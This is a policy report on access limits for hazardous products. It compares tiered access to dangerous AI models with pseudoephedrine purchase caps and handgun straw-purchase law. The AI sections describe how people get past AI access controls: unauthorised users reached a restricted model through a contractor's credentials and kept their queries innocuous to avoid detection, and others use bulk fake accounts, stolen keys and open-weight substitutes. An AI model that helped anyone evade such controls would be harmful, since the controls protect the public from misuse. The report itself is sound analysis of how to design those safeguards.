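# Tiered access, per-customer limits and proxy purchasing for dangerous AI capabilities

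## How access limits work and how proxy buyers defeat them

Access limits are rules about who may obtain a hazardous product or service, and how much of it. Governments have long applied them to goods such as cold medicine, handguns and chemicals that can be used to make explosives. AI developers now apply them to models that can find and exploit software flaws or assist with advanced biology, and reserve the most hazardous functions for vetted customers. In both cases the seller checks the customer, usually at the time of sale or sign-up, but the person who uses the product to cause harm may be someone else.

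In a case from April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release and offered to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using the model since the day it was announced. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group relied partly on that person's credentials, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The group reportedly asked the model only for harmless things such as simple websites, which Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explained as a way to avoid Anthropic's notice. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating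 a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, so most of the detail rests on Bloomberg's account.

### Caps, permits and tiers

A quantity cap limits how much one customer may obtain in a set period. It makes sense where small amounts are useful and harm requires large ones. A permit is approval that a person or organisation must hold before buying or using something. It is meant to exclude unsuitable buyers, but on its own it does not limit how much a permit holder can obtain.

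Tiered access requires stronger proof of identity, purpose and security for more hazardous capabilities. The aim is to give users only the capability they have shown they need. A student who wants to learn how AI models work, for example, does not need one that can write attack code. The proposal *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts small, open models in a bottom tier for learners, and adds registration, identity checks and usage monitoring as capability rises. In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a range from models anyone can download, through access for vetted researchers, to models that stay on the developer's own servers.

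*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cyber defence, sorts the options into promoting access for lower-risk capabilities, managing it for riskier ones and denying it by default for the most dangerous. In one of its sample schemes for the strictest setting, very few people can use the system. The operator runs simulated attacks for other organisations and gives them the findings but not access to the tool.

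Permits and tiers both depend on a review of the applicant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind thinks such a review could work for a dual-use capability, one with both legitimate and harmful uses. The developer first decides which uses qualify and checks the applicant's stated purpose against that policy. It then runs know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify who a customer is and sometimes why they are buying. These could include checking a government-issued ID, searching terrorist lists and reviewing the applicant's past queries. After approval, the developer monitors whether queries fit the stated purpose and penalises customers who let unauthorised people use their accounts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that a developer can revoke access after misuse, and that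 a banned user then has to get past the identity check again.

Access limits are vulnerable because identity is much easier to check than intention. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for deciding which biology questions a model should refuse, recommends special access for verified scientists but warns of shared credentials, faked identities and the difficulty of verifying intent. A proxy buyer can pass an identity check with their own ID and lie only about who will use the product.

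### Four kinds of failure

A straw purchaser meets the conditions of sale and buys for someone who does not, or who wants more than the limit. The term is most familiar from American gun law. Hunter-Ed (2010), a hunter education course, says people use straw purchasers because they would fail the background check or do not want their names on the record. But buying for someone else is often innocent. According to PolicyRisk's *Cracking Down on Straw Buys* (2026), a rule that the US firearms regulator proposed in May 2026 would exempt gifts and purchases by parents and spouses, unless the law bars the recipient from having a gun. A seller may be unable to tell an innocent purchase from an illegal one, because the difference depends on a recipient the seller may never meet.

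Smurfing means splitting a large purchase among many buyers so that each stays under the cap. The practice is well known from banking. American banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in one day, and as Shah and colleagues recount, customers responded by splitting their transactions across several days or accounts, until lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime. Smurfing is easier with AI accounts because sellers can create fake buyers instead of recruiting real ones. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) reports on a study by the identity-management company Okta, which found sellers creating fake accounts in bulk to collect free trial credit and then passing their own customers' requests through those accounts.

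Sellers can also be complicit or careless. ATF, the US firearms regulator, asks gun dealers to watch for one person choosing the weapon while another pays, or for someone coaching the buyer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's "Know Your Customer" guidance gives exporters a similar list of red flags, including a customer's reluctance to discuss what a product is for. These warnings work only on sellers who want to heed them, and every seller earns money by not checking closely. Diversion can also happen at the wholesale level, which per-shopper limits at pharmacies do not cover. In July 1997 border agents found more than one million tablets of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant used to make methamphetamine, hidden in a motor home. According to the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), invoices indicated that the tablets had gone to a wholesale grocer.

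In the fourth kind of failure, a thief takes an approved buyer's credentials. Chavanne writes that Okta's researchers examined data stolen from 5,871 compromised computers in 162 countries and found thousands of login tokens that still worked, though many were for general company logins and not specifically for AI. Theft can be easier to detect than a straw purchase because the victim has a reason to complain, while a willing straw purchaser pays the bill quietly. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes victims facing charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Better account security helps against thieves but does little about customers who share access on purpose. The Mythos case seems closer to deliberate sharing, since nothing in the reports suggests that anyone stole the contractor's access.

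### Diversion and displacement

All four failures end in diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold good or service to an unauthorised user or use. Giffords, an American gun-control group, defines gun trafficking as the diversion of guns from lawful commerce into the illegal market. Hendrycks and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a facility in Singapore that buys advanced AI chips under a valid licence and then illegally reroutes them to China.

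Displacement is a shift to another source, product or method when one route is restricted, and it can happen without anyone breaking the limit. The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026, and Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of open-weight models, which anyone can download, rose sharply. A person who runs such a model on a rented server has no provider checking requests or banning accounts. Forum mentions are only a rough guide to what criminals use, but the alternatives do exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

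The two problems call for different remedies, and progress on one can worsen the other. Catching more straw purchasers reduces diversion but gives the remaining would-be buyers a stronger reason to look elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of buyers and detection

Suppose an operation needs *Q* units per period and the cap is *L* units per person. The organiser needs *n* = *Q*/*L* buyers, rounded up. If the authorities catch each buyer with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that they catch none is (1 − *d*)^*n*. The table shows the results for an operation that needs 100 units.

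| Cap per person (*L*) | Buyers needed (*n*) | Chance that none is caught, *d* = 5% | Chance that none is caught, *d* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | about 60% | about 95% |
| 5 | 20 | about 36% | about 90% |
| 1 | 100 | about 0.6% | about 61% |

Halving the cap from 10 units to 5 noticeably raises the organiser's risk of being caught when the detection rate is 5%, but has little effect when it is 0.5%. At the lower rate, even a cap of one unit leaves the organiser about as safe as a cap of 10 does at the higher rate. For small values of *d*, the formula is close to *e*^(−*dQ*/*L*), so for a given *Q* the risk depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the cap. Cutting the cap to a tenth has roughly the same effect as a tenfold increase in the detection rate, but it also restricts every lawful customer who needs more than the new limit.

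A cap does nothing when the quantity needed, *Q*, is no larger than the per-customer limit, *L*, because one buyer is then enough. Similarly, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) says it is hard to argue that a developer's safeguards keep risk low where a small number of requests can cause significant harm. An organiser who can wait ten periods can get 10*L* through one buyer, provided the product does not spoil and nobody adds up the purchases across periods.

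With permits, the same formula works against the issuer. If 2,000 people at approved organisations can use a restricted model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 86%. These figures are invented, but David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, made a similar argument in response to the Mythos report. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies and that each additional person made a leak more likely.

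Recruits also want payment. If each of *n* recruits charges a fee *f*, the organiser pays *nf* on top of the purchase price, or *f*/*L* per unit, so halving the cap doubles the cost of recruitment. The fee should also depend on the chance of detection, since recruits who fear a penalty will ask for more when it is likelier. Suppose a recruit wants $50 for the work and regards getting caught as a loss of $10,000. At a 5% chance of detection, a fair fee is $550, and 20 recruits cost $11,000. At 0.5%, the fee falls to $100 and the total to $2,000. Someone buying to resell at a profit may give up at the higher figure, but someone planning a single act of violence may still pay it because they don't need to make a profit.

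Several of these assumptions fail in practice:

- **Independence.** Recruits often share an address, a payment card or an organiser. If their fates are tied together, the chance that all of them escape is higher than the formula gives for the same *d*. In the extreme case, where either all are caught or none, it is 95% in place of 60% for ten buyers at 5% detection. On the other hand, shared details give investigators something to search for, so *d* itself may rise as the network grows, and one arrest may expose everyone.
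- **A fixed fee.** The first recruits may be friends who ask for nothing, and strangers cost more. With stolen or fake accounts the fee can even be negative: Okta saw access to AI models on sale at discounts of 70 to 90%, according to Chavanne, so evading the provider's checks cost less than buying honestly.
- **Buyers who do not inform.** If each recruit has a 2% chance of going to the police, then with 20 recruits and 0.5% detection the chance of escape falls from about 90% to about 60%. A reward for informants could do more than a much tighter cap.

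The formula also assumes that a single arrest ends the operation. If the organiser can replace a lost buyer and carry on, a 5% detection rate only raises the average number of recruits needed from 10 to about 10.5. A cap therefore relies on somebody tracing caught buyers to the organiser.

### What would count as success

Access limits are meant to reduce harm, but the figures that are easiest to collect do not measure harm. Recorded sales can fall because lawful customers gave up or because buyers moved to sellers who keep no records. A model can refuse more requests because more people are attempting misuse or because its safeguard classifier (an automated filter that blocks hazardous requests or answers) has started blocking harmless ones. Arrests may rise because policing has improved or because crime has increased.

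Clymer and colleagues propose a measure that starts from harm. They write the expected yearly damage as

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts to cause a large-scale harm, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on it, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time such people are willing to spend. The developer estimates *R* for a world without its model and for a world with the model and its safeguards in place. The difference is the harm that the model adds, and the safeguards succeed if it stays below a threshold set in advance. To find out how much the safeguards help, paid testers try to extract harmful answers, and the developer records how long it takes them. Bans and identity checks count as extra time.

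This frames the question correctly, but the method fits proxy buying poorly. The model assumes that an AI assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, but a straw purchaser costs money and may save a great deal of time. Testers also cannot break the law, so the developer has to rely on expert judgement for illegal ways around the identity check, presumably including buying a stolen account. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, possibly including the assumption that attempts are independent, and suggest choosing cautious values to compensate.

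A full account of a cap's benefits would also subtract the harm buyers still do with substitutes and the losses to lawful users. If a cap moves every dangerous buyer to an equally good substitute, it prevents no harm, even if sales of the original product fall steeply. Losses to lawful users can also cause harm. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that if developers keep powerful cyber tools from all defenders while attackers obtain similar ones elsewhere, the defenders' systems become easier to break into.

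## Cold medicine: purchase caps on pseudoephedrine

Small illegal laboratories in the United States made methamphetamine from the pseudoephedrine in cold and allergy medicines. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) explains that regulators chose to control pseudoephedrine because making it takes a large industrial process, so production is concentrated, while the other ingredients have many substitutes and lawful uses.

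Congress first regulated pseudoephedrine as a bulk powder, in a 1988 law that exempted finished medicines. Laws passed in 1996 and 2000 tightened the rules on finished medicines but exempted tablets in blister packs. Each time, methamphetamine producers switched to products that were still unregulated. In 2004 police reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents, and states began to restrict how much each shopper could buy. Congress then set national limits in the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect in 2006.

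The federal cap is 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, the same figures most of the state laws used. Shops must keep the medicine behind the counter or locked away and check the customer's identification. They must also record the customer's name, address and signature, the product, the quantity and the time of sale in a logbook. A few states, including Iowa and Minnesota, set a lower monthly limit.

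### How NPLEx blocks a sale

Each paper logbook covered only one shop, so a customer who had reached the limit could buy more at another pharmacy, and police had to visit each shop to compare records. The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx) puts the records of all participating shops into one database. When a clerk enters a customer's identification and the quantity, the system checks that person's purchases in every participating state. If the new purchase would exceed the daily or monthly limit, the system sends the clerk an alert to stop the sale. The clerk can override the block in an emergency, such as a threat of violence.

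The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the system in *Drug Control* (2013). Seventeen states were using NPLEx by December 2012, at no charge, because pseudoephedrine manufacturers paid for it through their trade association. In 2011, when 11 states took part, NPLEx recorded about 15.5 million purchases and blocked about 435,000 more, or 2.7% of all attempts. Some of the blocked customers may have lost track of how much they had bought, and any of them could still ask someone else to buy the medicine for them.

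Blocking sales also made some police investigations harder. Indiana and Tennessee had previously used systems that allowed excessive purchases and reported them to the police, who could then seek a search warrant because the buyer had broken the law. Under NPLEx, buyers stopped at the limit, and officers told GAO that investigations took longer. The system enforced the cap *L* in the buyers-and-detection formula more strictly but may have lowered the chance of detection *d*.

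### Laboratory incidents fell and then rose

GAO analysed nearly 149,000 laboratory incidents that police reported to the DEA between 2002 and 2011. An incident could be a working laboratory, a dumpsite, or a find of chemicals or glassware. GAO also interviewed officials in six states, four that tracked sales electronically and two that required a prescription.

Nationally, laboratory incidents fell from 24,155 in 2004 to 6,951 in 2007, then climbed to 15,314 in 2010. The states that had tracked sales electronically the longest did no better. Kentucky, which started tracking in 2008, went from 442 incidents that year to 1,758 in 2011. Over the same three years Tennessee went from 834 to 2,326 and Oklahoma from 194 to 1,006, although both had tracked sales since 2006. These figures suggest that holding each customer to the limit was not enough to keep pseudoephedrine from the laboratories.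 They do not mean that tracking made matters worse, since incidents rose across much of the country.

Officials gave GAO two main reasons for the rebound. One was a new small-batch method that let users make their own supply with less pseudoephedrine. Among the laboratories police seized from 2008 to 2011 that had a recorded capacity, more than 87% could make less than two ounces at a time. Producers who needed less pseudoephedrine also needed fewer buyers, so the same cap became easier to evade.

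The other reason was smurfing, in which people bought the medicine on someone else's behalf. Some users asked relatives and friends to buy for them, while larger groups sold to brokers, who often supplied the big Californian laboratories of Mexican trafficking organisations. Recruits included students, elderly people, homeless people and gang members. A box that cost $7 or less in a pharmacy resold for between $30 and $100. The average box in the 2011 NPLEx records held about 2 grams, so one person could buy four or five a month within the limit, for a gross profit of roughly $100 to $400. GAO doesn't say how recruits and brokers split the money, but the margin left plenty to pay people for purchases that set off no alert.

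False identification made the rings harder to trace. In 2012 police in Tennessee uncovered a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine. The tracking system blocked only one of their purchases. Eight people using their own names could have bought about 650 grams in that time within the federal cap, so the false IDs may have done more to hide the buyers than to increase the amount they bought. Prosecutors responded by asking for eyewitness evidence of purchases, which takes many more officers than a database search.

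### How much of the fall came from the caps

Officials credited the early fall in incidents mainly to the sales restrictions. Dobkin and colleagues tested that belief by using the fact that 35 states adopted restrictions at different times between 2004 and 2006. Their basic model is

*Yₛₜ* = *β* · *OTCₛₜ* + *αₛ* + *γₜ* + *εₛₜ*

where *Yₛₜ* is the number of laboratories that police discovered in state *s* in month *t*, and *OTCₛₜ* is 0 before the state's restriction on over-the-counter sales and 1 afterwards. The term *αₛ* absorbs lasting differences between states, *γₜ* absorbs whatever changed everywhere in a given month, and *εₛₜ* is the remaining error. The effect of the law is *β*. Their preferred figure also allows each state its own trend, and comes to about five fewer laboratories per state per month, from an average of 13.9. That is a fall of 36%.

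National incidents fell by 71% between 2004 and 2007, so a large part of the decline probably had other causes. The decline also began before most of the laws did. Several large chains planned to restrict sales nationwide around August 2005, whatever the local law, which would make the laws look less effective than they were. Dobkin and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 22 states that had acted before then and got similar results.

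Police discover only some laboratories, and the logbooks may have helped them find a larger share. If a law halved the number of laboratories but raised the chance of discovery by 10%, discoveries would fall by only 45%. The 36% may therefore be a slight underestimate. It also measures the combined effect of several rules. *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, a study of shoppers, points out that pharmacy restrictions usually arrive together, so it is hard to separate the effect of the cap from that of the ID check or the locked cabinet.

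The results for drug use were much less encouraging. Dobkin and colleagues found no significant change in how often employees or hospital patients tested positive for amphetamines. The workplace estimate was precise enough to make a fall of more than about 10% unlikely. The price of methamphetamine hardly moved from its average of $49 a gram, purity did not drop, and arrests did not change. The laboratory data end in March 2008, so the study covers the period when the restrictions seemed to be working and misses most of the rebound.

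An earlier government action, taken in 1995 against suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients, had a far larger effect. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that methamphetamine's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, although the disruption was temporary. A handful of large suppliers is easier to police than millions of shoppers, and producers had no equally good source ready.

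### Australia's Project STOP

Australia's tracking system, Project STOP, relies more on the pharmacist. It began in Queensland in November 2005. The pharmacist enters the customer's photo ID, and if that person has bought pseudoephedrine recently, the screen lists their purchases over the previous 100 days. The pharmacist can then sell, refuse, or make a "safety sale", selling to avoid a confrontation but recording a suspicion.

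In *Assessing the utility of Project STOP in reducing pseudoephedrine diversion*, Ferris, Devaney and colleagues (2016) analysed eight years of these records alongside police data on laboratories. They treated anyone with 21 or more transactions in a year as a suspected "pseudo-runner", the Australian term for a smurf. The number of suspected pseudo-runners peaked at 648 in 2010, then fell by 20% in 2011 and a further 12% in 2012.

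The trend in laboratory detections was different. Detections had been falling since January 2004, well before Project STOP existed. They then rose by almost 9% a month between July 2008 and August 2009, just after the system reached 90% of the state's pharmacies, and stayed roughly flat until the data ended in 2013. Ferris and colleagues offer several explanations. Pseudoephedrine may have come from other states or from abroad, and producers may have switched to methods that did not need it. Police training also improved in 2008, so officers may have found a larger share of existing laboratories. New controls on equipment that year seem to have led producers to replace medium-sized laboratories with a greater number of small ones.

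Counting suspected runners can also mislead because the database identifies people who buy repeatedly under one ID, while smurfing spreads purchases over many IDs. A drop in heavy buyers could therefore mean less diversion or better organised diversion. Ferris and colleagues saw a hint of better organisation. Their annual count produced 3,149 suspects, but the police alert had flagged only 1,289 people over the whole period, which suggests that some buyers timed their purchases to avoid the alert.

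Advocates of the system have made stronger claims. A press release on Scoop, a New Zealand news site, quotes that country's Pharmacy Guild as saying that Project STOP contributed to a 23% fall in the number of laboratories in Queensland. The decline started almost two years before the system did, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the system contributed to it.

### Prescription rules and the neighbouring states

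Oregon in July 2006 and Mississippi in July 2010 went further and required a prescription. By the end of 2012, 63 cities and counties in Missouri had done the same. This replaced a quantity cap with a kind of permit, since the law set no maximum amount but required a clinician to approve each patient. A recruit could no longer buy a box just by showing a driving licence.

Incidents then fell steeply in both states, but they also fell in most neighboring states. The table uses GAO's counts and starts from the last full year before each rule.

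| State | Incidents before | Incidents in 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oregon** (from 2005) | 232 | 11 | −95% |
| Washington | 547 | 33 | −94% |
| Nevada | 86 | 16 | −81% |
| Idaho | 35 | 8 | −77% |
| California | 510 | 122 | −76% |
| **Mississippi** (from 2009) | 960 | 321 | −67% |
| Louisiana | 163 | 70 | −57% |
| Alabama | 673 | 293 | −56% |
| Arkansas | 671 | 308 | −54% |
| Tennessee | 1,494 | 2,326 | +56% |

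Washington had no prescription rule and had almost the same results as Oregon. Part of the 2011 decline may also be due to less reporting. The DEA paid for laboratory clean-ups, which gave local police a reason to report the laboratories they found, but the funding lapsed from February to October that year.

GAO used a statistical model to estimate the effect of Oregon's prescription rule. It compared the change in Oregon's rate of incidents with the change in other states, adjusting for factors such as police numbers, drug arrests and distance from Mexico. GAO estimated that the rule reduced the rate by more than 90%, but cautioned that the rate was already low and falling. A second method confirmed only the direction of the effect. Two studies from 2012, one led by James Cunningham and the other by Christopher Stomberg and Arun Sharma, had reached the opposite conclusion about Oregon. GAO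 attributed the disagreement to differences in method and in the data, since the DEA's database gained more than 30,000 incidents during 2012.

Oregon is a poor test in any case, because its rule came within months of the federal law. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) made this point in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production...* and studied Mississippi instead. They compared the state with a "synthetic Mississippi", a weighted average of other places chosen to resemble it before its law. In the two years after the law, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 estimated for the synthetic version. When the researchers ran the same procedure on every other state as if it had passed the law, none showed so large an effect.

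That estimate depends heavily on which states Mississippi is compared with. Tennessee, Missouri and Kentucky made up 73% of the synthetic state, and incidents rose in all of them. Almost all the rest was the District of Columbia, where police reported three incidents in ten years. Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana, where incidents fell by more than half, had no weight. If Mississippi had followed those three neighbours, it would have had about 430 incidents in 2011, and its actual 321 would be only 25% lower. But that comparison may understate the effect, since Arkansas also tightened its rules in 2011.

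Other evidence suggests that the rule had an effect. Mississippi's seizures dropped sharply in the second half of 2010, before the DEA's money ran out. In Missouri, incidents rose by nearly 7% statewide between 2010 and 2011 but fell by almost half in the south-east, where most of the towns with prescription rules were. Together, the studies make it likely that prescription rules reduced the number of laboratories, but they do not show by how much.

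Buyers could also get around the rule by crossing state borders. People with Mississippi IDs made more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring NPLEx states up to July 2012. Some of those buyers surely had colds, but police reported that smurfing groups had moved their buying to Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee. Oregon police traced the pseudoephedrine in some of their remaining cases, and it had always come from another state. If some Mississippi producers moved as well, they would have raised the count in Tennessee and made the law look more effective than it was. Arkansas and Alabama later passed laws that stopped most Mississippi residents from buying there without a prescription.

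### Imported methamphetamine

The number of laboratories fell, but the supply of methamphetamine did not, because much of it came from elsewhere. The DEA estimated that smaller domestic laboratories produced about 35% of what Americans consumed in 2004. Dobkin and colleagues calculate that the restrictions cut production capacity within a state by about 26%. Multiplying the two gives a loss of roughly 9% of national supply, which importers could easily replace.

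They seem to have done so. By one government estimate, large laboratories, most of them in Mexico, supplied 65% of American methamphetamine just before the state laws and 80% afterwards. Between 2004 and 2006 the amount seized at the south-western border rose by 19%, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%. Seizures also depend on how hard the authorities look, but these figures are consistent with the steady prices and drug tests. The DEA later estimated, in a figure GAO cited in 2013, that Mexican organisations made about 80% of the methamphetamine consumed in the United States, including what they made in California.

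Displacement also ran from Mexico to the United States. Mexico restricted imports of pseudoephedrine in 2008 and 2009, and Cunningham and colleagues say this led to a revival of American laboratories. This is a third cause of the revival, besides the two that officials gave GAO, and it helps to explain why Mexican organisations were buying from American smurfs.

Prescription rules did no better against imports. Cunningham and colleagues found no effect on the price of methamphetamine in Mississippi, although the state's price data were noisy. In Oregon, a regional drug-enforcement programme reported that the imported drug was still widely available. According to the medical review *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, the share of Americans aged 12 and over who had used methamphetamine in the past year rose by 195% between 2010 and 2018, and about two million people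 used it in 2019.

The fall in laboratories was still valuable because they cause fires, burns and toxic waste, often in family homes. Police reported more than 21,000 affected children between 2002 and 2011. Tennessee spent about $70 million over five years on foster care for children it removed from homes with laboratories. An Oregon child-welfare official told GAO that the state had not taken a child from a home with an active laboratory since 2007.

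### What the restrictions cost patients

The federal cap rarely limits someone who is treating a cold. Ferris and colleagues give a maximum dose for most Australian cold medicines that works out at 240 milligrams a day, so the 9 grams allowed under the cap would last more than five weeks. The larger burdens are showing ID, waiting at the counter and finding the pharmacy open. Families who send one person to buy for everyone may also reach the limit, and NPLEx cannot distinguish them from smurfs.

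A prescription rule affects far more people. In Mississippi, pharmacies sold or dispensed about 749,000 packs and prescriptions of pseudoephedrine in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011, a drop of 74%, though the over-the-counter figures exclude Walmart. If most of the missing customers had been patients, many would presumably have switched to phenylephrine, the decongestant that manufacturers offer as an unrestricted alternative, but its sales fell by 4%. GAO took this as a possible sign that some of the earlier pseudoephedrine sales had gone to methamphetamine producers, though estimates of how much they diverted vary greatly. But patients may also have gone without a decongestant or thought phenylephrine a poor substitute, and manufacturers had recalled several phenylephrine products around that time.

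GAO could not quantify the cost to patients, which would include travel, time off work and doctors' fees, and would burden people without insurance most. Pharmacy boards and patient groups in the two states reported few or no complaints, but nobody had surveyed patients there since the rules took effect.

The manufacturers had a financial interest in this question. They paid for NPLEx, which keeps pseudoephedrine on sale without a prescription, and they argued that prescription rules would add to doctors' workloads. But a 2011 study commissioned by their own trade association found that visits to health-care providers in Oregon had not grown significantly, because patients could get a prescription by telephone or fax.

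## Handguns: purchase permits, monthly limits and straw buyers

American gun dealers, like pharmacists, can check only the customer at the counter. A monthly limit can slow a gun trafficker who buys in bulk, just as a limit on medicine can slow a methamphetamine producer who needs many boxes. But someone planning a murder needs only one gun, and only a permit requirement or a background check can block a single purchase.

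Before a licensed dealer can sell a gun, the customer must give personal details, show photo identification and pass a background check. The check is meant to stop people whom federal law bars from having guns, such as convicted felons, but a straw purchaser can pass the check and buy a gun for them.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Every customer of a licensed gun dealer fills in federal Form 4473 and declares on it whether they are the "actual transferee/buyer" of the gun. It is a crime to knowingly make a false statement to a dealer about a fact material to the lawfulness of the sale. Prosecutors therefore have to show that the customer was buying for someone else at the time of the sale and knew the declaration was false.

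Prosecutors in a straw-purchase case do not have to show that the real buyer was barred from owning a gun, the Supreme Court ruled in *Abramski v. United States* (2014). Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, had bought a handgun for his uncle and declared that he was the actual buyer. He argued that the false answer did not affect the legality of the sale because his uncle could lawfully own a gun. He lost 5–4 (SCOTUSblog, *Abramski v. United States*). Justice Kagan's majority opinion held that the dealer's duties to check identity and keep records apply to the real buyer. The Court considered the lie material because the dealer could not lawfully have sold the gun knowing that Abramski was buying it for someone else. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought the statute did not forbid one eligible person from buying for another.

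Someone who pays for a gun and gives it as a genuine gift counts as the actual buyer, not a straw buyer, so a case may depend on who supplied the money and when.

Until 2022 prosecutors mainly used this false-statement offence because no federal crime specifically covered straw purchasing. Congress then created two new offences, one for straw purchasing and one for trafficking. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2024) explains that the first applies to a person who buys for someone else while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, one of three things about the recipient:

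- the law bars the recipient from having a gun;
- the recipient plans to use it in a felony, an act of terrorism or a drug-trafficking crime;
- the recipient plans to pass it to somebody in either of those groups.

Under the U.S. Code, a straw buyer faces up to 15 years in prison, or up to 25 if they knew or had reasonable cause to believe that someone would use the gun to commit a felony. The trafficking offence covers anyone who transfers or receives a gun if it would be a felony for the recipient to have it.

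Under the new straw-purchasing offence, prosecutors must show what the buyer knew or should have suspected about the recipient, but not that the buyer lied to the dealer. The offence would not cover Abramski's purchase for his law-abiding uncle. Prosecutors can still use the older offence of lying to the dealer in such cases, and it may be easier to prove when the recipient's plans are unclear.

The best data on enforcement come from ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)*, a multi-volume study of the gun trade. ATF surveyed its agents about 9,708 closed trafficking investigations opened between 2017 and 2021, nearly all before the new offences existed. Agents referred suspects for prosecution in 35% of these cases, according to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis*. Of the people referred, 74% were indicted, and 92% of those indicted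 were convicted. The most common prison sentence was between one month and two years.

In a quarter of the investigations, agents used milder tactics such as a verbal warning, a warning letter or a seizure, and 65% of those cases ended without a referral. ATF's *Summary and Conclusions* treats this as proof that the tactics deter trafficking, but a closed case shows only that agents stopped working on it. A buyer who received a warning may have kept buying. Light penalties also keep down the fees that recruits demand.

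### How guns leave the legal market

Agents identified at least one trafficking channel in 8,373 cases. The table combines the shares in ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used* with ATF's later figures on the number of guns per case.

| Channel | Share of cases | Average guns per case |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed dealers | 40.7% | 20.1 |
| Straw purchasers or straw purchasing rings | 39.5% | 11.4 |
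| Theft from licensed dealers | 17.3% | 13.9 |
| Theft from private owners | 7.9% | 14.0 |
| Licensed dealers who trafficked guns themselves | 1.6% | 57.3 |

The categories overlap. Agents found both straw purchasers and unlicensed dealers in 778 cases, probably because unlicensed dealers resell guns that straw purchasers buy. The shares also reflect which cases ATF takes on. It has no direct jurisdiction over thefts from private owners, so their true share is probably larger.

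Federal law does not require a background check when one private person sells a gun to another. Unlicensed dealers exploit this by buying guns mainly to resell them, which is illegal without a licence, although occasional private sales are legal. An older estimate cited by the National Academies put 30 to 40% of all gun transactions in this secondary market of private sales. Limits on licensed dealers' sales affect this market only indirectly, by restricting the supply of guns entering it.

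Straw purchasing seems particularly linked to violence. Agents linked trafficked guns to a shooting in 24% of the straw-purchasing cases where they had the information, compared with 16% for unlicensed dealing and 15% for trafficking overall. About 60% of the people who ended up with the guns had a previous felony conviction. Women made up 16% of the traffickers whom agents identified, and 72% of those women were straw purchasers.

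Traffickers moved five guns or fewer in 57% of the cases with a known quantity, and the median was four, but 55 cases with more than 250 guns each accounted for 59% of all the guns. Under a limit of one gun a month, a single buyer would need almost a year to obtain the 11 guns in an average straw-purchasing case, or the organiser would need 11 buyers to do it in a month. The limit would hinder the typical four-gun case much less. It might hinder the few very large operations most if they relied on retail purchases, but many large seizures consisted of parts and homemade weapons that no dealer had sold.

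### Virginia's one-handgun-a-month law

In July 1993 Virginia, a well-known source of guns for criminals in New York and other north-eastern cities, limited most buyers to one handgun a month. Weil and Knox's *Effects of limiting handgun purchases on interstate transfer of firearms* (1996) used ATF's tracing records to examine whether the flow had changed. Weil worked at the Center to Prevent Handgun Violence, which campaigned for gun control.

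ATF traces a gun by using its serial number to follow records from the manufacturer to the dealer to the first retail buyer. Weil and Knox studied 14,606 guns that dealers in the south-east had sold between September 1989 and March 1995 and that police had later recovered in criminal investigations. They compared the odds that a gun came from Virginia, rather than another south-eastern state, for guns sold before and after the law took effect.

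| Where police recovered the gun | From Virginia, sold before the law | From Virginia, sold after the law | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 3,201 of 11,876 (27%) | 519 of 2,730 (19%) | 0.64 (0.58–0.71) |
| Five north-eastern states | 1,103 of 3,169 (34.8%) | 142 of 919 (15.5%) | 0.34 (0.28–0.41) |

In the north-east, the odds that a gun came from Virginia were 0.53 before the law (1,103 Virginian guns to 2,066 others) and 0.18 afterwards (142 to 777). The odds fell by about two-thirds (a ratio of 0.34), while Virginia's share of the guns fell by a little more than half.

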